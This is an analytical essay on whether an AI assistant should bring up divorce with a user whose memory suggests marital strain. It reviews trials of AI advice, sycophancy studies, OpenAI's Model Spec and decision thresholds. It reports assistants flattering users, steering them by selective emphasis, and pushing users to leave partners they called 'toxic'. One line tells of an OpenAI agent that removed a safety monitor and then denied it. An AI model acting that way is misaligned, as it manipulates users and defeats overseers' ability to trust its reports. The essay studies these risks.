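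An assistant following this example would have to account for how screening differs from acting on a hunch. A clinic can ask every woman the same questions, so no patient has to wonder what she did to prompt them. If Ana's assistant asks whether her husband frightens her, it has singled her out, and she will want to know why. The clinic's questions are also about what has happened to the patient and don't propose a divorce, so she can answer truthfully without having any view about her marriage.

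The trials also suggest that an assistant should know what help it can offer before it asks. Giving only a phone number resembles the brief help that made no measurable difference, although it takes little effort and could matter a great deal to one person. An assistant is available every day, unlike a home visitor, but the successful programmes relied on trained people who could treat depression and connect women with local services.

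Two trials looked for harm from the screening questions themselves and found none. In one, 591 women completed a questionnaire designed to detect such harm, which asked, for example, whether the screening had made life at home more difficult. Most studies of harm took place in person, though, and USPSTF warns that a partner may overhear the answers during a virtual visit. An assistant's question also stays on Ana's phone, where her husband could read it later if he knows the passcode.

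## What an assistant's advice does to the people who receive it

The screening trials measured what happened to women after a clinician asked about violence. Trials of AI advice are newer, and nearly all of them study people who agreed to seek it, but they are still the best guide to how much weight Ana might give an assistant's remark about her marriage.

### A 20-minute talk with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

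In eight conditions, participants talked with the model about their own problem. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the researchers told the model to follow safety guidance drawn from therapy, whether they told it to suggest concrete steps, and whether they gave it the participant's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, participants talked about a hobby. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

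| What people talked about | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| A hobby | 59.5% |
| A personal problem | 75.6% |
| A personal problem, without personal details | 73.6% |
| A personal problem, with personal details | 77.7% |

Of the three settings, only access to personal details reliably made people likelier to follow the advice, and it added just four percentage points.

The 75.6% is hard to interpret without the figure for hobbies. Three in five people reported following advice from a chat about a hobby, and some of them were probably just being agreeable. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered or given the answer that sounded best. Someone who reports following advice to talk to her husband may have been about to talk to him anyway.

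A grading model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and they showed no sign of becoming more cautious as the stakes rose. The grading instructions listed divorce as an example of very high-consequence advice, but most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial can't show whether anyone would leave a husband because GPT-4o suggested it. People also followed advice more often when it surprised them, though the researchers did not vary surprise on purpose. It would be worrying if the same pattern held for an unexpected remark about separation.

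The advice did not make people happier. Right after the chat, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may be due more to the kind of person who follows advice than to the advice itself. Giving the model personal details improved well-being at the follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group.

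The trial was also safer than ordinary use because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which was already over a year old at the time. Newer models may advise better or persuade more effectively, but we can't tell which from this trial.

Luettgau and colleagues suspect that an assistant with months of memory would have a larger effect than theirs, which had only people's answers to a questionnaire. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a shorter memory in *Tailored to you* (2026). For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to an assistant about topics such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained relationship. One version of the assistant remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a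 survey the person had filled in, and a third started afresh each day.

Repeated conversations were the main cause of changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed, whether or not it remembered anything. Memory and survey data had some effect on how people sought advice and what they disclosed. Ana's trust in her assistant may therefore come more from eight months of talking to it than from anything it has stored. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to stop this.

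### When the assistant takes the user's side

Advice is easy to follow when it agrees with what a person already thinks. In the study that found 6% of Claude conversations were requests for personal guidance, Anthropic also measured how often Claude was sycophantic. A Claude model graded whether the assistant was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave proportionate praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 33%).

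One reason is that people argue with Claude more about relationships, pushing back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, twice the rate in those without it. Anthropic thinks Claude finds it harder to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side. A common failure was agreeing outright that the other person was at fault. If Ana disputed a fair remark about her husband, she could keep adding details the assistant couldn't check until it gave way.

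Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that contained the same kinds of pushback. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The models differed in other ways too, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was testing its own product.

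Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how this kind of agreement affects people. They first gave 11 models posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

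The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers, compared with the other version, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label detectably changed these judgments of the conflict, so telling Ana that she is talking to an AI would probably not protect her from flattery.

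The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Everyone in the live experiment used a chatbot, so part of the gap between the groups may have come from the non-sycophantic model persuading people to apologise. The researchers steered people towards fairly minor conflicts and measured their intentions straight after the chat. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) plausibly suggest that the effect arose because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

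A sycophantic assistant might tell Ana that she has nothing to apologise for. That could help her if her husband belittles her, but it would be bad advice if she has been snapping at him because she sleeps five hours a night. If the assistant has guessed that she wants to leave, it could also agree that she should, even though she has never said she wants to.

The harm may extend beyond a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies. One assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and tracked their attitudes to their relationships over time. If an assistant's easy agreement makes talking to a husband feel more effortful, the assistant could help cause the dissatisfaction it later detects, as a feed can.

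### Conversations that people regret

Experiments can't show how often these effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort people's view of reality, replace their moral judgments or take over actions that ought to express their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because transcripts seldom show what the person did next.

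Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. In the worst conversations about romantic relationships, the assistant did much more than name a decision. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and some users ended relationships on that basis.

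The 8% measures the potential for harm, not how many of these people were harmed. A pattern of asking "what should I do" could be enough for a moderate rating, and people ask their friends that all the time. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt that the words weren't theirs. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

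Ana already does something similar. She asks the assistant to help word her apologies, and if she sends its text unchanged, she may accept blame for something she doesn't believe she did. Her husband would then be responding to a view of the quarrel that she never held.

Users' ratings were a poor warning sign. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, while those in which people had visibly acted against their values received a much lower share. People seem to like the help when they get it, and some change their minds after using it. The study covers only Claude, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it could easily miss dependence that grows over months.

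### Following advice without changing course

The UK trial relied on people's reports of what they had done. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision directly. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

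| | GPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. Maier and colleagues object to Cheng's comparison of models with humans because most of the humans were Reddit users, who tend to be argumentative. In this experiment, ordinary participants giving advice in a private chat were less harsh, but the AI was still far more sycophantic than they were.

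The AI's own suggestions help explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the people it was talking to, and when it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

This may also explain part of the UK result. If an assistant mostly recommends what people were already going to do, nearly everyone will report following its advice, and their lives will change little. It also means a model's answer to a test question about divorce may be a poor guide to what it would tell Ana after eight months of conversation.

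Assistants can be more persuasive when they argue for a position. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. But in a 2026 study by Landes and colleagues, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

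An assistant that has concluded Ana should leave and aims to convince her is more like the political persuader than the donation adviser. It also has enough information about her to give good reasons. But none of these experiments involved a marriage.

### Help that nobody asked for

People in all of these studies had agreed to a conversation about the matter in question, whereas Ana has only asked about rents. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on unrequested help with office work. In the first, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. They either asked for help or received a message offering it, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. They then rated how willing they were to accept the help and how far the helper threatened their sense of themselves, for example by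 making them question their competence.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, compared two kinds of unrequested help from an AI built into PowerPoint. The AI either offered to work on some ideas and waited for the worker to agree, or delivered a finished draft.

| Situation | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Colleague, after a request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
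| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, after a request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| AI, after a request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| AI offers and waits | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| AI delivers a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening in both experiments, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept it or to use the tool again. The effect was modest for AI helpers, at roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Asking permission first did not reliably reduce the threat, so a polite "Would you like to talk about this?" may not make an intrusion harmless.

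The researchers measured people's intentions in imagined situations. The result might be stronger for Ana, because earlier research on human helpers found that unrequested help is most threatening when the task matters to a person's identity, and a marriage usually matters more than a set of slides. It might also be weaker, because an open question about what she hopes to find in another city doesn't imply that she is incompetent. She would also probably find an offer to discuss lawyers less threatening than an email the assistant had already sent to one.

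No trial appears to have tested what happens when an assistant raises a life-changing decision that the user hasn't mentioned. The closest studies start from people's own plans. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) used AI-generated future selves to help young adults think about their choices, but the participants supplied all 192 decisions. Most concerned education, work or where to live, and only six were about relationships or family.

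In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), 107 people discussed their careers with an AI agent meant to encourage reflection. Those who received more demands from the agent reported more doubt. The agent may have pressed people who were already unsure, and the link weakened when the researchers excluded the activity with the most demands. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with persistent questions, even when each one is open-ended.

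A trial that told randomly chosen wives they might want a divorce would be hard to justify. Luettgau and colleagues write that deliberately varying the seriousness of people's problems would be ethically very challenging, and this trial would be ethically worse. Researchers could more easily test the milder response of asking an open question. With users' consent, they could have an assistant add one to some practical answers and not to others, then check whether people welcomed it, brought up anything important or stopped confiding in the assistant.

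### How much a nudge can do

There is far more research on nudges, but its main result is in dispute. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies of changes such as new defaults, reminders and clearer labels. On average, these changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The analysis also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

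Later that year, a reply whose first author was also Maximilian Maier corrected for this bias and put the average at 0.04, with a range that included zero. The reply found the evidence inconclusive for nudges that rearrange the options, such as defaults. Putting one-bedroom flats first would be a nudge of this kind. The effects also varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

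A tiny average effect could still matter for an assistant with many users. Suppose that people's leaning towards separation follows a bell curve, and that the 4% with the strongest leaning are seriously considering it. If a nudge moved everyone's leaning up by 0.43 standard deviations, the share seriously considering separation would rise to 9.3%. If it moved everyone by only 0.04 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 4.36%, or 3,600 more people in every million.

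Nobody has shown that a nudge can alter a life-changing preference, since the studies mostly concern simpler behaviour, such as what people eat or whether they save energy. But most of them tested the same fixed nudge on everyone, whereas an assistant could choose a different one for each person, repeat it every morning and keep whichever ones worked.

### The adviser people would choose

People rate agreeable assistants highly, but they may want more than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each answered by three AI advisers. The first recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended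 the opposite. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

When people chose which adviser to ask about a similar dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favoured. The adviser that shared both their values and their decision got 31%, and the one that shared only their decision got 29%. Perhaps people look for an adviser who understands what they care about and can show them something they have missed. But the researchers inferred each person's "favoured" option from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would do, so some of the advice counted as disagreement may have matched what people wanted.

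The preference weakened when people considered having the same advisers draft a message or act for them. People also rejected every adviser more often, in 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about letting an AI act for them, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult. The consulting and acting choices used the same six situations, so those two figures can be compared fairly directly, but the drafting tasks used different situations.

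Those figures also mean people were willing to let an AI act in more than 60% of cases. Some of the tasks were personal, including an apology and a conflict with someone close, and people accepted an AI about as often for these as for screening job candidates. The choices were hypothetical, and people might hesitate if a real husband were going to read the message. They also knew what the task was before they handed it over, whereas Ana would not if her assistant acted on a guess.

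## What developers tell assistants to do, and what tests find

Whether Ana's assistant brings up her marriage depends partly on how its developer trained it to behave. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which it rewrote on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Ana's situation is one of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the two philosophically and practically similar, so the October 2025 version is still a useful guide to most of the rules.

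Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. A user can override a user-level rule by explicitly saying so, while even hints, such as a user's history, can override a "guideline". Eight months of conversation with Ana can therefore change the assistant's tone.

### Goals that Ana has not set

OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to consider the user's history and likely goals as well as the literal wording of a request, and to think about how to help with long-term goals. But the assistant must not pursue a goal on its own unless the user's instructions state it or logically require it. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it may "in no circumstances" message the peer itself. By the same reasoning, it would not be allowed to write to Ana's husband or a lawyer.

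The ban applies even if the assistant is right about what Ana needs. OpenAI requires an agent to work within an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must check with the user. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent first confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. If Ana set up a search for flats in this way, the scope might include viewings and a maximum rent, but it wouldn't include a divorce lawyer, even if the assistant was sure she would need one.

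If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should tell the user and ask for approval. But asking Ana for permission to contact a divorce lawyer would bring up a divorce she hasn't mentioned. The assistant would have reason to suggest a lawyer during a search for flats only if it had already concluded that the search was part of a divorce. The rule on scope keeps the assistant from acting on that conclusion but gives little guidance on whether to mention it.

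OpenAI counts web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects, which the assistant should minimize. A search for divorce lawyers that included Ana's name would count, even though the search tool only reads pages. In 2026 OpenAI moved this rule from the root level to the user level, as Mowshowitz notes with some regret. Ana could now relax it with an explicit instruction, but the assistant's guess about what she would like doesn't count as one.

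OpenAI also forbids the assistant to adopt extra goals, including earning revenue for OpenAI and enforcing morality. An assistant that set out to save marriages or to free unhappy wives would break this rule.

### What it may conclude from her history

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people can't infer anyone's wishes without assumptions about what humans tend to want. OpenAI supplies some of these assumptions. By default, the assistant should assume that users have an average, reasonable person's goals and a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and human flourishing.

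The assumption about average people protects Ana somewhat, since the average married user isn't planning to leave. The assumption about self-actualisation is harder to apply, because people may take it as a reason for Ana to go or to stay, depending on whether they see marriage as a confinement or a shared project. OpenAI calls these assumptions subtle and doesn't let them override instructions, but in Ana's case there are no instructions about her marriage.

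The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on memories and past conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it for German IT teams. The model shouldn't use something it remembers "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or seen by the wrong person. It should keep what a user said separate from what it concluded, and it shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. Ana asked for help with apologies, but the assistant itself concluded that she is unhappy with her husband. Her question about rents doesn't establish that she wants to move.

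When a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. In another, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The same principle would matter to Ana if she told her assistant in March that she had thought of leaving her husband, then asked in April for help apologizing to him.

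This advice is in some tension with the advice on style, which, as Mowshowitz describes it, is that the model should work context into its answers silently or naturally when it can. That is sensible if Ana once mentioned that she is a vegetarian and now wants a soup recipe. But if the assistant silently acts on its guess that she will live alone and lists one-bedroom flats first, it nudges her towards living alone.

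According to KIberblick, OpenAI says users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. Those answers help Ana only if she suspects something and asks. The better solution is for the assistant to disclose its assumption but not the reasoning behind it. It could tell her that it has put one-bedroom flats first and ask whether she needs more space. She could then correct the size without learning that it had speculated about her marriage, though asking about the size before making the list would be simpler.

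### When silence misleads and speech steers

The 2026 Spec comes close to describing Ana's case. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. OpenAI also doesn't want the model to follow instructions only literally. It should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that the user may later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

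Several older provisions affect what the assistant may say or leave out. "Don't have an agenda" forbids it to steer users towards ends of its own, including by selective emphasis. Under the honesty rule, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth is lying by omission, but openly declining to answer a question is not. "Highlight possible misalignments" lets the assistant briefly point out that a conversation seems to be going against the user's broader goals, but it should then respect the user's decision. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the aim as a balance between avoiding an agenda and giving critical feedback.

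When Ana asks about rents, the assistant can keep quiet about its guess without lying by omission, because the guess is about her own wishes and she knows more about those than it does. She loses nothing she needs to understand her situation, although she may miss a chance to talk.

The answer is different if she lacks a fact she needs. Suppose she asks for help with a document that gives her half of the house to her husband, because she hopes it will calm things down at home. She would need to know what she would have left if they separated. If the assistant avoided the point because divorce is a delicate subject, its silence could cost her a great deal. A competent adviser would raise it with any married person who wanted to sign such a document, however happy the marriage, so the assistant can mention separation without relying on its guess.

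The assistant would start to steer her if it used the guess to choose what else to include. For example, in a reply about the house, it might add that the mental strain of people who divorce usually eases within two years, which would give her a reason to leave that she hadn't asked for. A reply that added only evidence of that kind would push her towards divorce even if every sentence were true.

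Looking for a conflict with Ana's broader goals is also risky, because people mention many goals over eight months. She might have written that she wanted to be a better wife, which her search for flats seems to go against, and also that she missed living alone, which staying in her marriage seems to go against. An assistant with a theory about her could pick a goal that supports it and claim to be respecting her values.

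Under the 2025 Spec, an assistant should do nothing when root rules conflict. That works well for purchases and emails. It would work badly for the document about the house if doing nothing meant saying nothing, because Ana could sign away her share while the assistant stayed silent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to have the same weakness, since the user usually loses little by waiting until morning, whereas Ana may lose something whether the assistant speaks or not.

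### When a user asks for a verdict

OpenAI has been more specific about users who do raise the subject. In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons.

This is sensible because ChatGPT has heard only one side and can't tell how the person would feel in two years, yet the person may well follow a confident answer. Marriage therapists have to tell clients that such decisions are the clients' own. Even a small tendency in ChatGPT to favour break-ups could affect a very large number of relationships, far more than the few affected by a bad friend's opinion.

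But a person who asks for an opinion has already weighed the risk of hearing one, and refusing to give it can be paternalistic too. Someone may come to ChatGPT because everyone else they could ask is friends with both partners. Questions and lists of pros and cons can also steer people. If the assistant's questions all lead toward one choice, an open opinion would serve the user better, because they could at least dispute it.

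Suppose Ana writes that her husband keeps her bank card and reads her messages, and asks whether she should leave. The assistant can tell her plainly that this is controlling behaviour and that it is serious, while leaving the decision to her. A rule against verdicts shouldn't prevent this, because the assistant can judge what she has described without forecasting her life after divorce. OpenAI compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

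Anthropic's study of personal guidance addresses a different concern, sycophancy. Its aims, such as a willingness to push back, are compatible with leaving the choice to the user, but they suit an assistant that states its opinions. An assistant trained only to withhold verdicts could avoid obvious flattery and still never tell Ana that she was being unfair to her husband.

In October 2025 OpenAI also added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section includes an example about relationship advice, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An assistant that sided with Ana in every quarrel might both isolate her and make her reliant on it. But the principle doesn't always favour staying, because a husband can also isolate his wife from her friends.

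If Ana says that she knows the decision is hers and still wants an opinion, the assistant has much less reason to withhold one. It could say which choice her account supports and what would change its mind. She might also ask for the strongest case for leaving. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the 2026 Spec lets users request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. So the assistant can argue for divorce if Ana asks it to, but it can't assume from her requests about flats that she wants to hear that argument.

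### Drafts from Forethought and Microsoft

In April 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published draft text that would give assistants more freedom to raise considerations the user hadn't asked about, provided they did so openly and in proportion to the stakes. An assistant therefore could not reorder a list of flats without telling the user.

Proportion is harder to apply, because in Ana's case high stakes are a reason both to speak and to stay silent. She may lose years if she is miserable and no one ever mentions separation. But if she isn't miserable, a remark about divorce may hurt her and damage her trust in the assistant, and could even make her doubt a good marriage. An assistant that considered only the harm silence might do would speak most readily about the decisions where a wrong guess does the most harm. The draft's principle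 works better when the assistant is sure of its facts, as with the document about the house, because higher stakes are then just a stronger reason to make sure she has understood.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

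These priorities suit agents that take actions well. If Ana told a Microsoft agent to stop searching for flats, it would have to stop, even if it had nearly found the ideal one. The priorities protect her less from what an assistant says, because she can interrupt a booking but can't object to a sentence about her marriage until she has read it.

### Tests of how assistants answer

A model may not follow its published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week before the rewrite, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec. These tests predate the new guidance on memories, and outside researchers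 have designed tests that bear more directly on large personal decisions.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. They used language models to write and check simulated user requests, and another model to grade the assistants' replies. Of the benchmark's six parts, "Defer Important Decisions" is the closest to Ana's case. It tests whether an assistant leaves consequential choices to the user. The other five test whether the assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries.

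The assistants gave low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest across the benchmark but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better. These models are now old, so the ranking may have changed, but Anthropic's results show why an overall score can mislead. An assistant could tell Ana that the decision is hers and, in the same reply, try to change the values she would use to make it, for example by arguing that independence matters more than loyalty.

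In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) tested models on 100 life-decision scenarios. They checked whether the models changed their answers under pressure from the user, and had a language model grade free-form replies for safety. Some models gave way, while others, including OpenAI's o4-mini, held firm. The models with the best safety scores often asked clarifying questions instead of telling people what to do. The researchers could also make a model more or less cautious by directly altering its internal activity, so developers seem able to adjust caution.

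The rubric penalised directive advice, so a model lost marks for telling a user to leave an abusive partner. Many people would think that advice correct. The lower score may be defensible because violence can get worse when a victim tries to leave, and "leave tonight" may be dangerous without a plan. But if the rubric penalises only the directive tone, it will penalise good and bad advice equally. The table shows how three possible replies to someone whose partner hits her would do on two separate questions.

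| Reply | Does it leave the choice to her? | Does it help keep her safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to leave tonight | No | Possibly, but it may put her in danger if she has no plan |
| Asks only what she values in the relationship | Yes | No |
| Calls the hitting abuse, asks whether she is safe now, and offers a helpline and help with a plan | Yes | Yes |

A grader that considered only the first question would rate the second reply as highly as the third. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test might teach it to answer a frightened woman with thoughtful questions about her values. A better rubric would score safety separately and allow direct advice when someone is in immediate danger. It would also have to distinguish violence from ordinary unhappiness, or a model could earn points by treating every quarrel as abuse.

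### Testing what an assistant brings up

In both studies the user raises the decision, so neither tests what an assistant would do with Ana, who asks about flats and whose marriage appears only in the assistant's memory. Testing that would require invented users with long histories and known wishes, like those in *HorizonBench*.

The test would also need more than one score. Suppose it has 120 histories like Ana's, 24 from users who are weighing separation and 96 from users who aren't, as in the earlier illustration. If a correct response means mentioning separation only to those who are weighing it, an assistant that never mentions it will be right 80% of the time, and one that always does will be right 20% of the time. The first assistant scores much higher, although it has helped none of the 24. Researchers should report both how often an assistant fails to raise the subject with people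 who would have welcomed it and how often it intrudes on those who wouldn't. Some of the 24 may not want to discuss separation with an assistant, so the invented users would also need preferences about that.

Researchers could detect nudges with a simple test. They could give an assistant the same request for flats with and without Ana's apologies in its memory, and repeat this many times to allow for chance. The apologies have no bearing on how many bedrooms she needs, so if one-bedroom flats consistently ranked higher when the apologies were present, the assistant would be acting on a guess about her marriage, whatever explanation it gave her for the order.

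## When to stay silent, ask, or name the decision

To train an assistant for cases like Ana's, a developer would first have to decide when the assistant should bring up separation. A method from interface design can help decide this. It shows which of the values that go into it matter, though it can't supply them.

### Horvitz's method

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program called LookOut. It read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

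To choose between these, Horvitz gives each response two values, one for users who have the goal and one for users who don't. If *p* is the probability that the user has it,

expected value = *p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if not).

The program picks the response with the highest expected value. Opening the calendar is the most helpful response if the user wants it and the most annoying if not, and asking falls in between in both cases. So doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants the calendar opened is low, asking is best when it is middling, and acting is best when it is high, with a threshold at each switch. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it interrupts.

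LookOut faced an easier decision than Ana's assistant. If it guessed wrong, the user only had to close a window, and the program could soon check its guess by seeing whether the user opened the calendar. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, point out that a system that stays silent can't observe whether the user needed help. Their version of the method covers agents that can stay silent, ask, assist or act, and counts the chance to speak later as part of the value of silence. It also requires a verified record of what the user has allowed. An agent can't infer permission from behaviour, and no benefit is large enough to replace it.

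### Thresholds for Ana

Let *p* be the probability that Ana is weighing separation and would welcome the subject. The table uses losses instead of values, so lower is better. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Loss if she is and would | Loss if not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 6 | 0 | 6*p* |
| Ask | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2*p* |
| Name the decision | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8*p* |
| Act | 1 | 100 | 100 − 99*p* |

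Silence costs 6 in the first case because Ana goes on struggling with the decision alone. An open question halves that, since she may or may not take the opening. The thresholds are the points at which two responses have the same expected loss:

silence and asking: 6*p* = 1 + 2*p*, so *p* = 25%

asking and naming: 1 + 2*p* = 8 − 8*p*, so *p* = 70%.

The assistant should therefore stay silent below 25%, ask an open question between 25% and 70%, and name the decision above 70%. Acting has a higher loss than naming the decision in both columns, so it is worse at every probability. Even if Ana wants to leave, an assistant that writes to a lawyer before talking to her takes away her choice of lawyer and timing. It has no reason to do that as long as it can consult her.

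The earlier calculation from her four requests gave a 20% chance that she is weighing separation. At *p* = 20%, the expected losses are 1.2 for silence, 1.4 for asking, 6.4 for naming the decision and 80.2 for acting on it, so the assistant stays silent. The true *p* is probably lower, because some people who are weighing separation wouldn't want to discuss it with an assistant. If a quarter of them wouldn't, *p* is 15%.

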